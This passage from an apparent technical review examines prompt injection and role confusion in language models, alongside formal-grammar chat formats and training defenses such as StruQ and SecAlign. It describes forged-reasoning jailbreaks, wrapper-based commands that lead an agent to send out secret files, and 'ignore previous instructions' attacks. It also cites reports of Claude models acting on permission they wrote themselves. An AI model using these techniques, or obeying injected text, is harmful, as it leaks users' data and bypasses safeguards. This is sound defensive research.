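2. They made a copy of each passage for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and put that role's markers around it. Random filler kept the position of the passage from giving the role away.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its internal state at every token of the passage, leaving out the markers themselves.
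4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the internal state.

For a token with internal state *h*, the probe calculates the probability of each role *r*:

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The weights *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are learned in training, and the sum runs over all the roles. Because the same passages appear in every role, the probe can succeed only by detecting how the markers change the model's internal state. The probability for the user role is the text's user score, which Ye and colleagues call "Userness". The scores for reasoning and the other roles are defined the same way. Ye and colleagues used a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations with correct markers.

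### Scores that follow the style

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model, gpt-oss-20b, writes out private reasoning before it answers, and they measured the reasoning score of this text under three conditions.

| Markers | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
| User markers around the whole conversation | 85% |

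In the last row, every word is marked as the user's, but the reasoning has a user score of only 2%, so the markers made almost no difference.

That test used only one conversation, so they ran a larger one with 200 conversations on four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. This time they put each whole conversation inside tool markers, as if it had come from a web page. The table shows the scores for the parts a user had written.

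| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The markers had only a small effect on the scores. If they determined the role, the user score would fall to nearly zero inside tool markers and the tool score would rise to nearly 100%. The markers had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, which kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool markers.

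Ye and colleagues conclude that style and markers change the model's internal state in the same direction, and that style changes it more. They call the result role confusion. "Style" is a loose term here, since user messages also differ from web text in subject and in what they ask for. The probes can't show which of these differences matters.

For system messages, position seems to be the main cue. When Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations and shuffled the turns, text at the start got a system score close to 100%, while a genuine system message inserted 100 tokens later got only about 5%. When a system message was in its normal place, its score still fell as the message went on. Ye and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b, but if this holds for other models, the last rules in a long system instruction may carry less authority than the first.

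They also gave this model 160 prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted. The ratio of the two scores predicted whether the user's instruction would win, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

### Attacks on an agent

High user scores inside tool markers are harmful only if models follow the commands there. To test whether they do, Ye and colleagues asked an agent built on gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of passwords or similar secrets to an outside server.

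Ye and colleagues varied only the text around the command, using 212 wrappers. Of these, 73 stated in plain words who was speaking, 42 copied headers from other models' chat formats, 67 used slightly altered formats and 30 gave no role. In each of 1,000 trials, they picked a wrapper and one of ten Wikipedia pages at random, and compared the command's average user score with what the agent did.

The agent sent the file in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of trials in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Wrappers that named the user as the speaker made up 24% of all wrappers but 100% of the top 5% by user score. A plain statement that the text comes from the user can therefore change how the model represents a command. The statement contains no special characters, so HTML escaping leaves it unchanged, and no tokenizer setting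 can remove its effect.

One could object that the user score merely records which role the wrapper names. Ye and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression, where *p* is the probability of success and *U* is the user score from 0 to 1:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01*U* + 0.84 (if the wrapper names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool)

For a wrapper that names the user, the predicted success rate rises from about 33% to 62% when the user score rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The user score therefore adds information beyond the named role. The calculation also accounts for the repeated use of each wrapper.

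Role confusion can also happen without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and then treat it as a real instruction in a later turn. An agent that needs the user's permission to act can then act on permission it wrote itself. The evidence is a handful of user reports, with no measured rate.

### Forged reasoning

A model normally acts on its own reasoning without checking it again. If it identifies that reasoning by style, an attacker should be able to get other text accepted the same way by imitating the style. Ye and colleagues tested this by adding a paragraph to each of 313 harmful requests. Each paragraph sounded like the model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. The paragraphs were in the user's messages, so a model that attributed them to the user would have had no reason to accept their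 conclusions.

The added paragraph raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from at most 4% to an average of 60% in six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%).

Ye and colleagues then had another model rewrite the paragraphs in ordinary prose while keeping the argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. They also changed one feature of the writing at a time:

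| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Rewrite everything | 20% | 10% |

The paper labels this table as results for gpt-oss-20b but elsewhere reports a success rate above 80% for that model, so the exact figures need some caution. The pattern is still informative, because replacing two words lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

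Even a space can affect the reasoning score. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so a "The" at the beginning has no space before it and gets a different token from a "The" in the middle of a sentence. Only the token without the space raises the score considerably. Ye and colleagues measured this effect only on the score, but it makes stray spaces like the one Husain found in Llama-2's format seem a little less harmless.

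### Does role confusion cause the failures?

Ye and colleagues argue that style causes role confusion, which causes the model to obey. The evidence for the first step is good. In all four models, changing the markers around a text had only a small effect on its scores. They tried the reverse only in gpt-oss-20b, where rewriting the forged reasoning inside the same markers sharply lowered its reasoning score.

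The second step is harder to establish, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Style might separately raise the reasoning score and make the model more compliant, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. The rewriting experiment has a related weakness. It changed wording along with style, so the rewritten paragraphs may have been less forceful as well as less like reasoning.

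Two results count against the alternative explanation, that forcefulness is what mattered. Absurd arguments didn't do much worse than plausible ones, although they should be less forceful. Replacing "The user" lowered both the score and the success rate, although it should hardly affect how persuasive a paragraph is.

Ye and colleagues also report that the success rate rose from 9% among the forged paragraphs with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% among those with the highest. They pooled the original paragraphs with the rewritten ones, which weakens this evidence. The rewritten paragraphs have low scores and rarely succeed, so the difference between the two sets could account for much of the trend. The agent experiment avoids this problem by keeping the command fixed and controlling for the role named in the wrapper, but it covers only one model and one command.

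A more direct test would change the role signal inside the model without changing the text. Wolf and colleagues did something similar with retokenized requests. When they added the missing refusal signal back, most refusals returned. If lowering a command's user score inside the model stopped the agent from obeying it, the causal claim would be much stronger. Ye and colleagues don't report such an experiment, so for now role confusion is a well-supported but unproven explanation of these attacks.

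### A second test with matched harmless text

Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, tested role probes on two other open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing* (October 2026). They compared five ways to detect prompt injection from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless documents in the same prompt layout. If the layouts differed, a detector could score well just by recognizing the format.

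They calculated the AUROC separately for attacks the model followed and attacks it didn't. The table compares the role probe with two other methods. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, and PIShield is a classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.

| Method | Qwen3.6, successful attacks | Qwen3.6, failed attacks | Gemma 4, successful attacks | Gemma 4, failed attacks |
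|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless text better than it separated failed ones, as the role confusion hypothesis predicts. The difference was small on Gemma 4. PIShield separated failed attacks better than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy both for a classifier to detect and for the model to reject.

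This supports Ye and colleagues less directly than it may seem, for two reasons:

- Gupta and Tembey put the outside document in the user's message, under a heading, and measured its system score instead of its user score. Their experiment therefore says nothing about whether commands in tool messages look like user text to the model.
- They strengthened their collection by replacing some failed attacks with successful ones that had an extra passage presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These made up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen3.6 but 234 of the 569 on Gemma 4. The extra passage could itself have raised the system score.

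The harmless documents also matched the attacks in layout but not in wording. The published examples include a web request and a passage of Jordanian labor law, neither of which contains instructions for an assistant. Some of the separation between harmless documents and attacks may therefore come from the instructions in the attacks. This is less of a concern when comparing successful and failed attacks, since both contain instructions.

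Ye and colleagues asked whether a mismatch between the marked role and the measured role could flag an injection before the model answers. At an AUROC of about 0.8, a harmless document outranks a successful attack about one time in five, which is too often for a filter that blocks documents on its own. Attention Tracker would be a better candidate on these two models. Both methods need access to the model's internal state, so customers who use a closed model through an API can't use either.

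Misreading a role also can't explain every failure. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B received an injection and a probe detected it. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

### Can models learn the boundary?

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognize that a command is in a tool message and so has no authority, whatever the wording, or it can recognize the command as a familiar kind of attack. They argue that current models mostly do the second, which would explain why models with nearly perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against attackers who keep changing their approach.

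Training a model to recognize attacks can also make it mistake legitimate text for an attack. If developers train the hiring assistant to treat any request to approve a candidate as suspicious, it may refuse the recruiter too. Likewise, a model that learns to discount text that sounds like reasoning may start to discount its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues worry that its written reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what it does next.

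Some commentary makes Ye and colleagues' conclusion sound more pessimistic than it is. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a passage that predicts "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception. Willison (2026) goes further and reads the work as confirming that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input, which Ye and colleagues don't claim. They list cleaner separation, through changes to model design and training, as an open research question, and other researchers are already training models to obey the marked boundary. The experiments support the more cautious view because they measure what existing models have learned, not what a differently trained model could learn.

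In their later write-up, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models detect that the text doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which would mean that the models still judge by style. This explanation is a guess from the models' behavior, because the researchers can't run their probes on closed models.

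## A formal grammar for model input: what it can guarantee

A model may infer who is speaking from style, but the software that prepares its input can record the speaker exactly. LangSec's approach requires a grammar that defines the valid inputs, and four rules are enough for a conversation.

### The grammar

The grammar divides the tokenizer's vocabulary into ordinary tokens, which represent text, and special tokens. It uses three special tokens: *s* starts a turn, *m* separates the role from the content, and *e* ends the turn.

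- A conversation is a list of turns.
- A turn is *s*, a role, *m*, content and *e*, in that order.
- A role is one of four ordinary tokens: system, user, assistant or tool.
- Content is any sequence of ordinary tokens, including an empty one.

If O is the set of ordinary tokens, one regular expression describes the whole language:

`(s (system|user|assistant|tool) m O* e)*`

The bar means "or", and the star means "any number of times, including none". The language is therefore regular, and a machine with four states can recognize it:

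| State | Token it accepts | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Between turns | *s* | Role |
| Role | one of the four role tokens | Separator |
| Separator | *m* | Content |
| Content | any ordinary token | Content |
| Content | *e* | Between turns |

The machine rejects the input if it reads any other token, and accepts if the input ends between turns. Real prompts usually end with an unfinished assistant turn for the model to complete. A checker can allow this with one more rule, and the language stays regular.

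### Why each sequence has one reading

A program can recover the messages from a valid sequence in only one way:

1. Roles and content never contain *s*, so every *s* starts a turn. Cutting the sequence before each *s* gives the turns, and no other division fits the grammar.
2. Each turn contains one *m* and one *e*. The token before *m* is the role, and everything between *m* and *e* is the content.
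3. The four roles have four different tokens, so the token identifies the role.

Two different lists of roles and content token sequences therefore can't produce the same sequence.

The proof works only if the content contains no special tokens, which encoding it separately ensures. If the software instead encodes the finished string in one call, the resulting sequence may still be valid and have only one reading, but that reading can differ from the application's list of messages.

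The content also decodes to exactly one text, the one the application started with, if the tokenizer doesn't add spaces or change characters. The grammar doesn't rule out retokenized content, so a checker may need to test for it separately.

### Two conversations that become one string

The guarantee disappears if the markers are ordinary text. For example, a toy format might use U for the user, T for a tool, an equals sign after the role and a semicolon to end the turn.

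| Messages | Markers as ordinary text | Reserved markers |
|---|---|---|
| One from the user, `red;T=blue` | `U=red;T=blue;` | *s* U *m* red;T=blue *e* |
| One from the user, `red`, and one from a tool, `blue` | `U=red;T=blue;` | *s* U *m* red *e* *s* T *m* blue *e* |

Both lists become the same string, so no later program or model can determine which one the application had, even with a better parser. If the grammar allows semicolons in content, the string has two structures and the grammar is ambiguous. If it forbids them, the grammar is unambiguous, but every parser parses the first list as the second.

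The older Mistral AI format had part of this weakness, because users could type its instruction markers. But each model reply ended with a reserved number, which made a complete past exchange harder to forge.

### Length prefixes

Another solution is to state the length of the content before the content. The first conversation in the table becomes `U10:red;T=blue` and the second becomes `U3:redT4:blue`. A program reads the number and takes exactly that many characters, so the content can include anything, even markers, without escaping.

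LangSec's first principle, to use the simplest language that will do the job, counts against this format, because a format with unlimited length fields isn't even context-free. A model's context window does limit the length, so a finite-state machine could parse the format, but it would need a separate state for each possible number of tokens remaining. The gpt-oss models have a context window of 131,072 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so the machine would need more than 100,000 states instead of four. An ordinary program can use a counter, so this objection is mostly theoretical.

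The practical objection to length prefixes is that a stated length can be wrong. The Heartbleed bug and the flaw in Android's package verifier both came from mishandled length fields. One wrong length also shifts every later boundary. If software shortens a long conversation by deleting its first 1,000 tokens, a reader using reserved markers can still find the start of the next real turn by looking for *s*. With length prefixes, a reader that begins in the middle of a CV could mistake the candidate's text for a role and a length.

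Markers have a similar weakness if the content can contain them. Sassaman and colleagues describe digital radio protocols in which noise can damage the marker at the start of a transmission. The receiver then keeps looking and may find a marker inside the message's content, so an attacker who controls only the content can inject a transmission without owning a radio. They note that fixed-length formats are regular languages, which helps avoid such attacks. A CV has no fixed length, but reserved tokens can still avoid the problem because ordinary content can't contain them.

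Length prefixes also suit programs better than models, because a model would have to count tokens to know where the CV ends. *LLMON* argues similarly that a parser can track many open levels of nesting on a stack, but a language model has no such mechanism. Its markup language therefore puts the full path in each label, such as "email.header.from", and places the label before the text.

### What software can check

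If the software meets the grammar's conditions, a checker placed just before the model can recover the role of every token. For the hiring assistant, it could confirm that the only system turn matches the developer's instruction word for word and that the CV is in a tool turn. This would catch an altered chat template that adds a sentence to the system message. The altered sequence is still valid under the grammar, so the checker has to compare the recovered messages with the application's original list.

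The recovered source is only as accurate as the label. If the application pastes the CV into the recruiter's message, the checker will attribute the CV to the user. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes cryptographically signing each segment of a prompt together with its labels, which include a type (instructions, content or data) and a trust rating. A program can then check whether the segment or its labels changed after signing, and whose key signed them. A grammar can't establish either fact, but someone still has to choose the right label. Ordinary software also has to verify the signature, because a model can't reliably do that calculation while reading.

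### Why a model is not a recognizer

A recognizer answers yes or no. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) defines a model with fixed weights θ as a total function:

*f*(θ): *T*\* → Δ(*V*)

Here *T*\* is the set of all token sequences, and Δ(*V*) is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary *V*. "Total" means the function has an output for every input. A model that receives a turn with no end, or a start token in the middle of a CV, still predicts a next token. It may output a warning that the input looks malformed, but that warning is also a prediction, so only a program outside the model can reliably reject the input.

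A valid sequence also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow its structure, as Ye and colleagues showed with role probes. Developers have to train that behavior, as StruQ attempted.

### OpenAI's Harmony format

Harmony, the chat format for gpt-oss, is close to the example grammar. Special tokens mark the boundaries between messages, and words in a header name the author and recipient. The header can also name a channel, which separates private reasoning from tool calls and final answers. According to OpenAI's model card, the models resolve conflicting instructions by ranking the roles, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool.

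The rendering code that OpenAI published shows which conditions the software meets. This table describes version 0.0.3 of the library.

| Condition | Does the library meet it? |
|---|---|
| Every marker is one reserved token | Yes. It stops with an error if a marker becomes several tokens. |
| Text can't produce reserved tokens | Yes. It encodes all names and content as ordinary text. |
| Different roles have different headers | Not always. A tool's name replaces its role. |
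| The parser rejects every invalid sequence | No. |

The first two conditions matter most, and the library handles both well. A candidate can type any Harmony marker without creating a special token.

The third condition fails because a tool message's header contains the tool's name but not the word "tool". If a tool had the same name as a role, its messages could produce exactly the same tokens as messages from that role. The rendering code requires a tool to have a name but doesn't check that name against the list of roles. An application that chooses its own tool names can easily avoid the problem, but one that loads other people's tools should check the tools' names first.

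The parser mainly reads the model's replies. Much like the machine above, it has three states (waiting for a start token, reading a header and reading content), but it is more permissive. While reading content, it stops only at certain end tokens, so it accepts a start token there as part of the message. It also decodes the header to text before searching for the channel marker, so ordinary tokens that spell the marker have the same effect as the special token. An operator who reused this parser to check prompts would miss both kinds of invalid input.

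The library also defines markers for the start and end of untrusted text, but the renderer never writes them, so only the header shows the CV's source.

A grammar also can't determine which messages belong in the prompt. OpenAI's model card says software should remove reasoning from earlier assistant turns. The library does this only if the last assistant message is a final answer, and then removes only the reasoning before the *first* final answer. The vLLM developers added their own rule, which removes all reasoning before the *latest* final answer. The same conversation can therefore produce two different valid prompts.

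### Other formats that use reserved tokens

Some software now builds the token sequence without producing a complete string. Mistral says its library converts a request directly to token IDs, while Hugging Face's produces a string first. vLLM has a similar renderer for Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines that has no Jinja template and "no faithful text form".

The Inkling code in vLLM has separate functions for encoding text and looking up special tokens, as the grammar requires. It also raises an error if a message contains an unsupported type of content. But the text function turns off only `add_special_tokens` when it calls Hugging Face's tokenizer, so a marker typed in the text could still become a special token unless the tokenizer's configuration prevents it. A developer can check this by encoding a marker's spelling with the text function and seeing whether the output contains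 the special token's ID.

*LLMON* has the same gap. It publishes a full grammar based on six special tokens and says that text needs no escaping because the markers are special tokens rather than characters. But in the workflow it describes, a converter writes everything as one string before the tokenizer runs. Text needs no escaping only if the software encodes it separately from the markers.

### Structured outputs and tool calls

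A grammar offers stronger protection when ordinary software reads the text. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) identifies two places where this happens. In structured output, a model writes data in a fixed format, such as JSON, for a program to parse. In a tool call, the model writes a command for a program to execute.

Maitai, a company that hosts models and routes requests to them, analyzed its customers' traffic. About 21.2% of requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap, so ordinary software was reading the model's output in roughly half of all requests. The figures come from one provider in early 2025, when agents were less common, so they are only a rough guide to how companies use models now.

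Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five founders of startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. Four used structured output, one had written a custom parser, and four had security concerns. None let AI change live systems without supervision. The researchers call these results anecdotal.

They worry that developers add parsers for model output as customers ask for features, without isolating these parsers from the rest of the application. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model write text that exploits a bug in the parser. A secure parser should therefore assume nothing about the model's output and return a clear error that the software can send back to the model for another attempt.

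Software can also prevent a model from producing invalid output. In a method by Willard and Louf, which von Hippel and Miyazono cite, the software tracks the model's output with a state machine for the desired language. Before the model chooses each token, the software rules out every token that would break the grammar.

Correct syntax isn't enough for safety, though. If the hiring assistant can write only a score from 0 to 100, a hidden instruction in the CV can't make it send an email but can still raise the score. Von Hippel and Miyazono therefore also call for rules about what a tool call may do, such as never deleting data from a database. Where such rules are too hard to enforce, they suggest running tools in isolation, for example on a temporary copy of the database.

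In one of their examples, the input is a configuration file, where invisible Unicode characters can contain instructions for a coding assistant while a human reviewer sees nothing unusual. The example grammar would accept these characters because they become ordinary tokens. Detecting this difference between what the model reads and what a person sees therefore requires a separate check on the characters.

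### CBCL: a formal language for agents

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) applies LangSec to messages between software agents. Each message in the Common Business Communication Language is a nested list in parentheses. The language has eight core message types, including "tell", "ask" and "reply", and agents can add new ones by sending each other a set of definitions called a dialect. For example, a logistics dialect can define a shipment-tracking message that expands into an ordinary "tell" message to the tracking service.

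Letting other agents extend a language is risky, because an extension could make it harder to parse or change the meaning of existing messages. CBCL has three rules for dialects:

- A definition can't refer to itself, directly or through other definitions.
- A dialect must declare its limits, up to 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking time.
- A dialect can't redefine the eight core message types.

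O'Connor's main result is that CBCL stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. In general, the union of two deterministic context-free languages may not be deterministic. Consider strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and strings of a's followed by twice as many b's. A deterministic machine with a stack can recognize either language but not their union, because the input up to the first b doesn't show whether to match each a with one b or two. CBCL avoids this problem by requiring every message in a dialect to start with the dialect's name, which determines the rules the parser uses. Each installation therefore keeps the language deterministic, and by induction so does any number of them, as long as no two installed dialects share a name.

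The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. O'Connor reports 176 theorems in about 5,400 lines, with no missing steps. The theorems show that the parser always stops, that it accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that the checks for the three rules work. Von Hippel and Miyazono had called it an open question whether AI could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. A year later, O'Connor used Claude Code and Codex to help with the proofs.

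The proofs cover only the Lean parser and the program extracted from it. The version intended for real use is about 11,000 lines of Rust, another programming language. O'Connor compares the Rust parser's results with the Lean program's on test inputs, which can find disagreements but can't rule them out.

O'Connor also suggests that choosing a deterministic context-free language makes a separate proof of unambiguity unnecessary. Every such language has an unambiguous grammar, but it can have ambiguous ones too. Subtractions such as 8 − 3 − 2 even form a regular language, yet the simple grammar given earlier allows two answers. CBCL avoids ambiguity because its grammar lets a parser choose the right rule by looking at the next symbol.

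The price is expressiveness. O'Connor lists four things a dialect can't do:

- transform nested data of any depth, such as flattening a list of lists
- make one field depend on another, as a checksum does
- repeat a step over a list of any length, such as adding up the items on an invoice
- check a message against an earlier one, such as confirming that a reply belongs to the right conversation

Developers have to write these operations in the application instead. Leaving out the last one weakens security, because an application that gets it wrong could accept a reply to a request it never sent. Speed isn't a serious problem, since parsing and checking a simple message took less than 400 nanoseconds on an Apple M4 chip, far less time than sending it over a network.

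CBCL's protection against prompt injection is less certain than O'Connor implies. The paper argues that an agent's parser never confuses instructions with data, and presents this as a remedy for a worm that spread between AI agents in 64.5% of attempts. This is true of the parser, but a "tell" message can contain any quoted sentence, and if the receiving agent passes that sentence to a language model, the model may follow it as an instruction. None of O'Connor's security tests, which cover malicious dialects and excessively nested messages, involves a language model.

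### Does natural language need a grammar?

The main objection to using LangSec here is that people write CVs, emails and questions in natural language, which has no formal grammar that separates safe text from harmful text. O'Connor accepts part of this objection and concludes that agents shouldn't use natural language as their message format. O'Connor argues that predicting whether an arbitrary message will cause harmful behavior is undecidable.

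That overstates the difficulty in one respect. If a model's reply has a maximum length, computing the reply to one message is a finite calculation, so an operator can run the model and look at the result. Undecidability matters when the model can start programs that may run forever. For ordinary replies, the obstacle is the number of possible messages. gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 10⁵³ sequences of ten tokens. People would still have to agree on which replies are harmful.

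The usual reply to the objection is that only the envelope needs a grammar. The example grammar accepts any ordinary tokens as content, so the content can be English, Malayalam or nonsense and doesn't need to be parsed. This fully answers the objection for ordinary programs, because they can agree on where the CV starts and ends without understanding it.

A formal envelope doesn't answer the objection for the model, which reads the envelope and the content together. In the hiring example, the harmful part of the CV is a grammatical sentence in the right place. The envelope can mark that sentence as coming from a document, but can't stop the model from acting on it.

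An application can reduce this risk by making some of the content formal too. If the hiring assistant needs a candidate's years of experience and professional licenses, a web form can accept only a number and choices from a fixed list. An attacker can lie in those fields but can't put an instruction in them. The description of past work still has to be free text, so it could contain a hidden instruction.

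## Training models to obey the marked boundary: StruQ and its successors

The uniqueness proof shows that software can find exactly where a CV begins and ends, but a model respects that boundary only if its developers train it to. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt at this, combining reserved markers, a filter and a new kind of fine-tuning. In one of its examples, an application rates CVs, and a candidate uses very small type to hide an instruction to print the top score.

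### How StruQ works

StruQ takes a query in two parts, a trusted instruction and untrusted data. Ordinary software prepares the query:

1. It deletes any text in the data that spells one of five reserved markers, along with every pair of hash signs. It repeats this until nothing changes.
2. It puts a header made of reserved tokens before the instruction, the data and the space for the reply.

The hash signs are there because the model had fairly often treated forged headers with two plain hash signs as real. A drawback of the rule is that a CV written in Markdown loses some of its headings.

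Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the data. In the rest, they also put a fake reply and imitation headers before the added instruction to make the first task look finished. They did not change examples that had no data. In every example, they trained the models to respond only to the real instruction.

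The injected instructions came from the same dataset as the real ones, so the model could not tell them apart by wording and had to use their place in the format. BIPIA, a similar method from the same period, trained models on injected instructions that differed from the real ones. A simple order to ignore previous instructions succeeded against the BIPIA model 5% of the time on BIPIA's test set, but 54% of the time on StruQ's.

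The table shows attack success rates on 208 tasks. TAP uses a second language model to keep rewriting the injection, with about 100 queries per task. GCG uses the target model's gradients to find an effective string. This requires access to the weights and about 256,000 queries.

| Attack | Llama 7B | Llama 7B with StruQ | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
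| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake reply with the real headers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ training hardly changed the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks using forged headers with a typo or different capitalization succeeded against the undefended models 85% to 93% of the time but never against the StruQ models.

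Even after this training, attacks that use the real headers would still work without the filter, according to Chen and colleagues. Like the filter, separate encoding would stop these attacks, but it wouldn't delete anything from the CV.

### SecAlign and the wrong answer

StruQ's training only raises the probability of the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this isn't enough, because a language model has so many possible answers that making one likelier may barely affect the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs: a good answer *g* to the real instruction and a bad answer *b* to the injected one. For an attacked input *x*, the model's preference for the good answer is

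*D* = log *P*(*g* | *x*) − log *P*(*b* | *x*)

If *D*₀ is the same quantity for the model before training, SecAlign minimizes

−log σ(*m*), where *m* = β(*D* − *D*₀)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model's preference for the good answer grows beyond its starting level. This method, direct preference optimization, is also common in ordinary safety training.

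Handwritten attacks on SecAlign models never succeeded. Optimized attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at most a quarter of their success rates against StruQ models. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on attacks against such defenses, notes that SecAlign kept StruQ's practice of filtering special tokens out of the data.

SecAlign did much worse in larger tests that its own developers reported in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). When no attack was present, SecAlign cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. GCG attacks succeeded against the defended model 53.8% of the time. Sizhe Chen is the lead author of all the papers on StruQ, SecAlign and their direct successors.

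SecAlign's training put every injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's request. When a user asked a model trained this way to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also uses the model's own good and bad answers instead of an older model's.

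| Injection position | Source of the answers | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End only | the model itself | 15.5% |
| Beginning or end | an older OpenAI model | 15.5% |
| Beginning or end | the model itself | 84.5% |

Chen and colleagues attribute a gain of 69 percentage points to the new positions, but the table shows that the gain required both changes. The final figure is higher than the undefended model's 59.8% because the training happened to fix two faults in that model, which had been failing to call tools and repeating calls. The researchers didn't see this effect in other models. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, but GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time on a separate test.

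### Position instead of role

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a shortcut at the other end of the prompt. Its fine-tuned models gave special authority only to the tokens nearest the beginning of the text. When the key instruction came later in the system message, after some general remarks, the models separated roles much less reliably. Role probes suggested something similar in gpt-oss-20b. The developer of a hiring assistant might therefore weaken the scoring rule by putting a paragraph about the company before it, and a test with a one-line system message wouldn't reveal the problem.

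OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, on an instruction hierarchy, which covers the full ranking of roles instead of StruQ's two parts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on conflicts between system and user instructions. The models didn't reliably follow the system message even when the conflict was only about formatting. They tended to favor certain kinds of instruction regardless of who gave them, and fine-tuning helped only modestly. The tests covered only system and user instructions, so they don't show how the same models treat commands in tool output.

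Chen and colleagues tested tool output on commercial models while evaluating Meta-SecAlign. The attacker in AgentDojo wants a harmful action, while the data in SEP, a set of 9,160 tasks, contains a harmless but unrelated request.

| Model | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | SEP attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 74.6% |

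The two newer models were much better than GPT-4o at resisting harmful commands but worse at ignoring harmless ones. A model that had learned to obey the boundary would ignore both. The pattern fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognize attacks instead of roles, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

### Marking every token

A role marker tells the model about a change of speaker once, at the start of a turn. The model has to carry that information through the whole CV, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that it probably fades over a long text. Their method, ISE, instead adds the role to every token's vector:

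*v* = *E*[*t*] + *S*[*r*]

*E*[*t*] is the token's usual vector, and *S* is a small table with one learned vector for each role *r* (system, user, data and output). Software sets *r* according to where the text came from. A candidate can choose the CV's words, and so its tokens, but nothing in the CV can change *r*. The word "approve" now has a different vector in the CV than in the developer's instruction.

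Wu and colleagues compared ISE with reserved markers alone on Llama-2 13B. After training on ordinary examples, ISE reduced the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 33.7%. After training that included attacks, it reduced the success rate of attacks in unfamiliar positions from 17.1% to 9.7%. They acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against attacks that adapt to the model.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces every pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation adds no trainable parameters, but the model still needs fine-tuning to use the rotated vectors.

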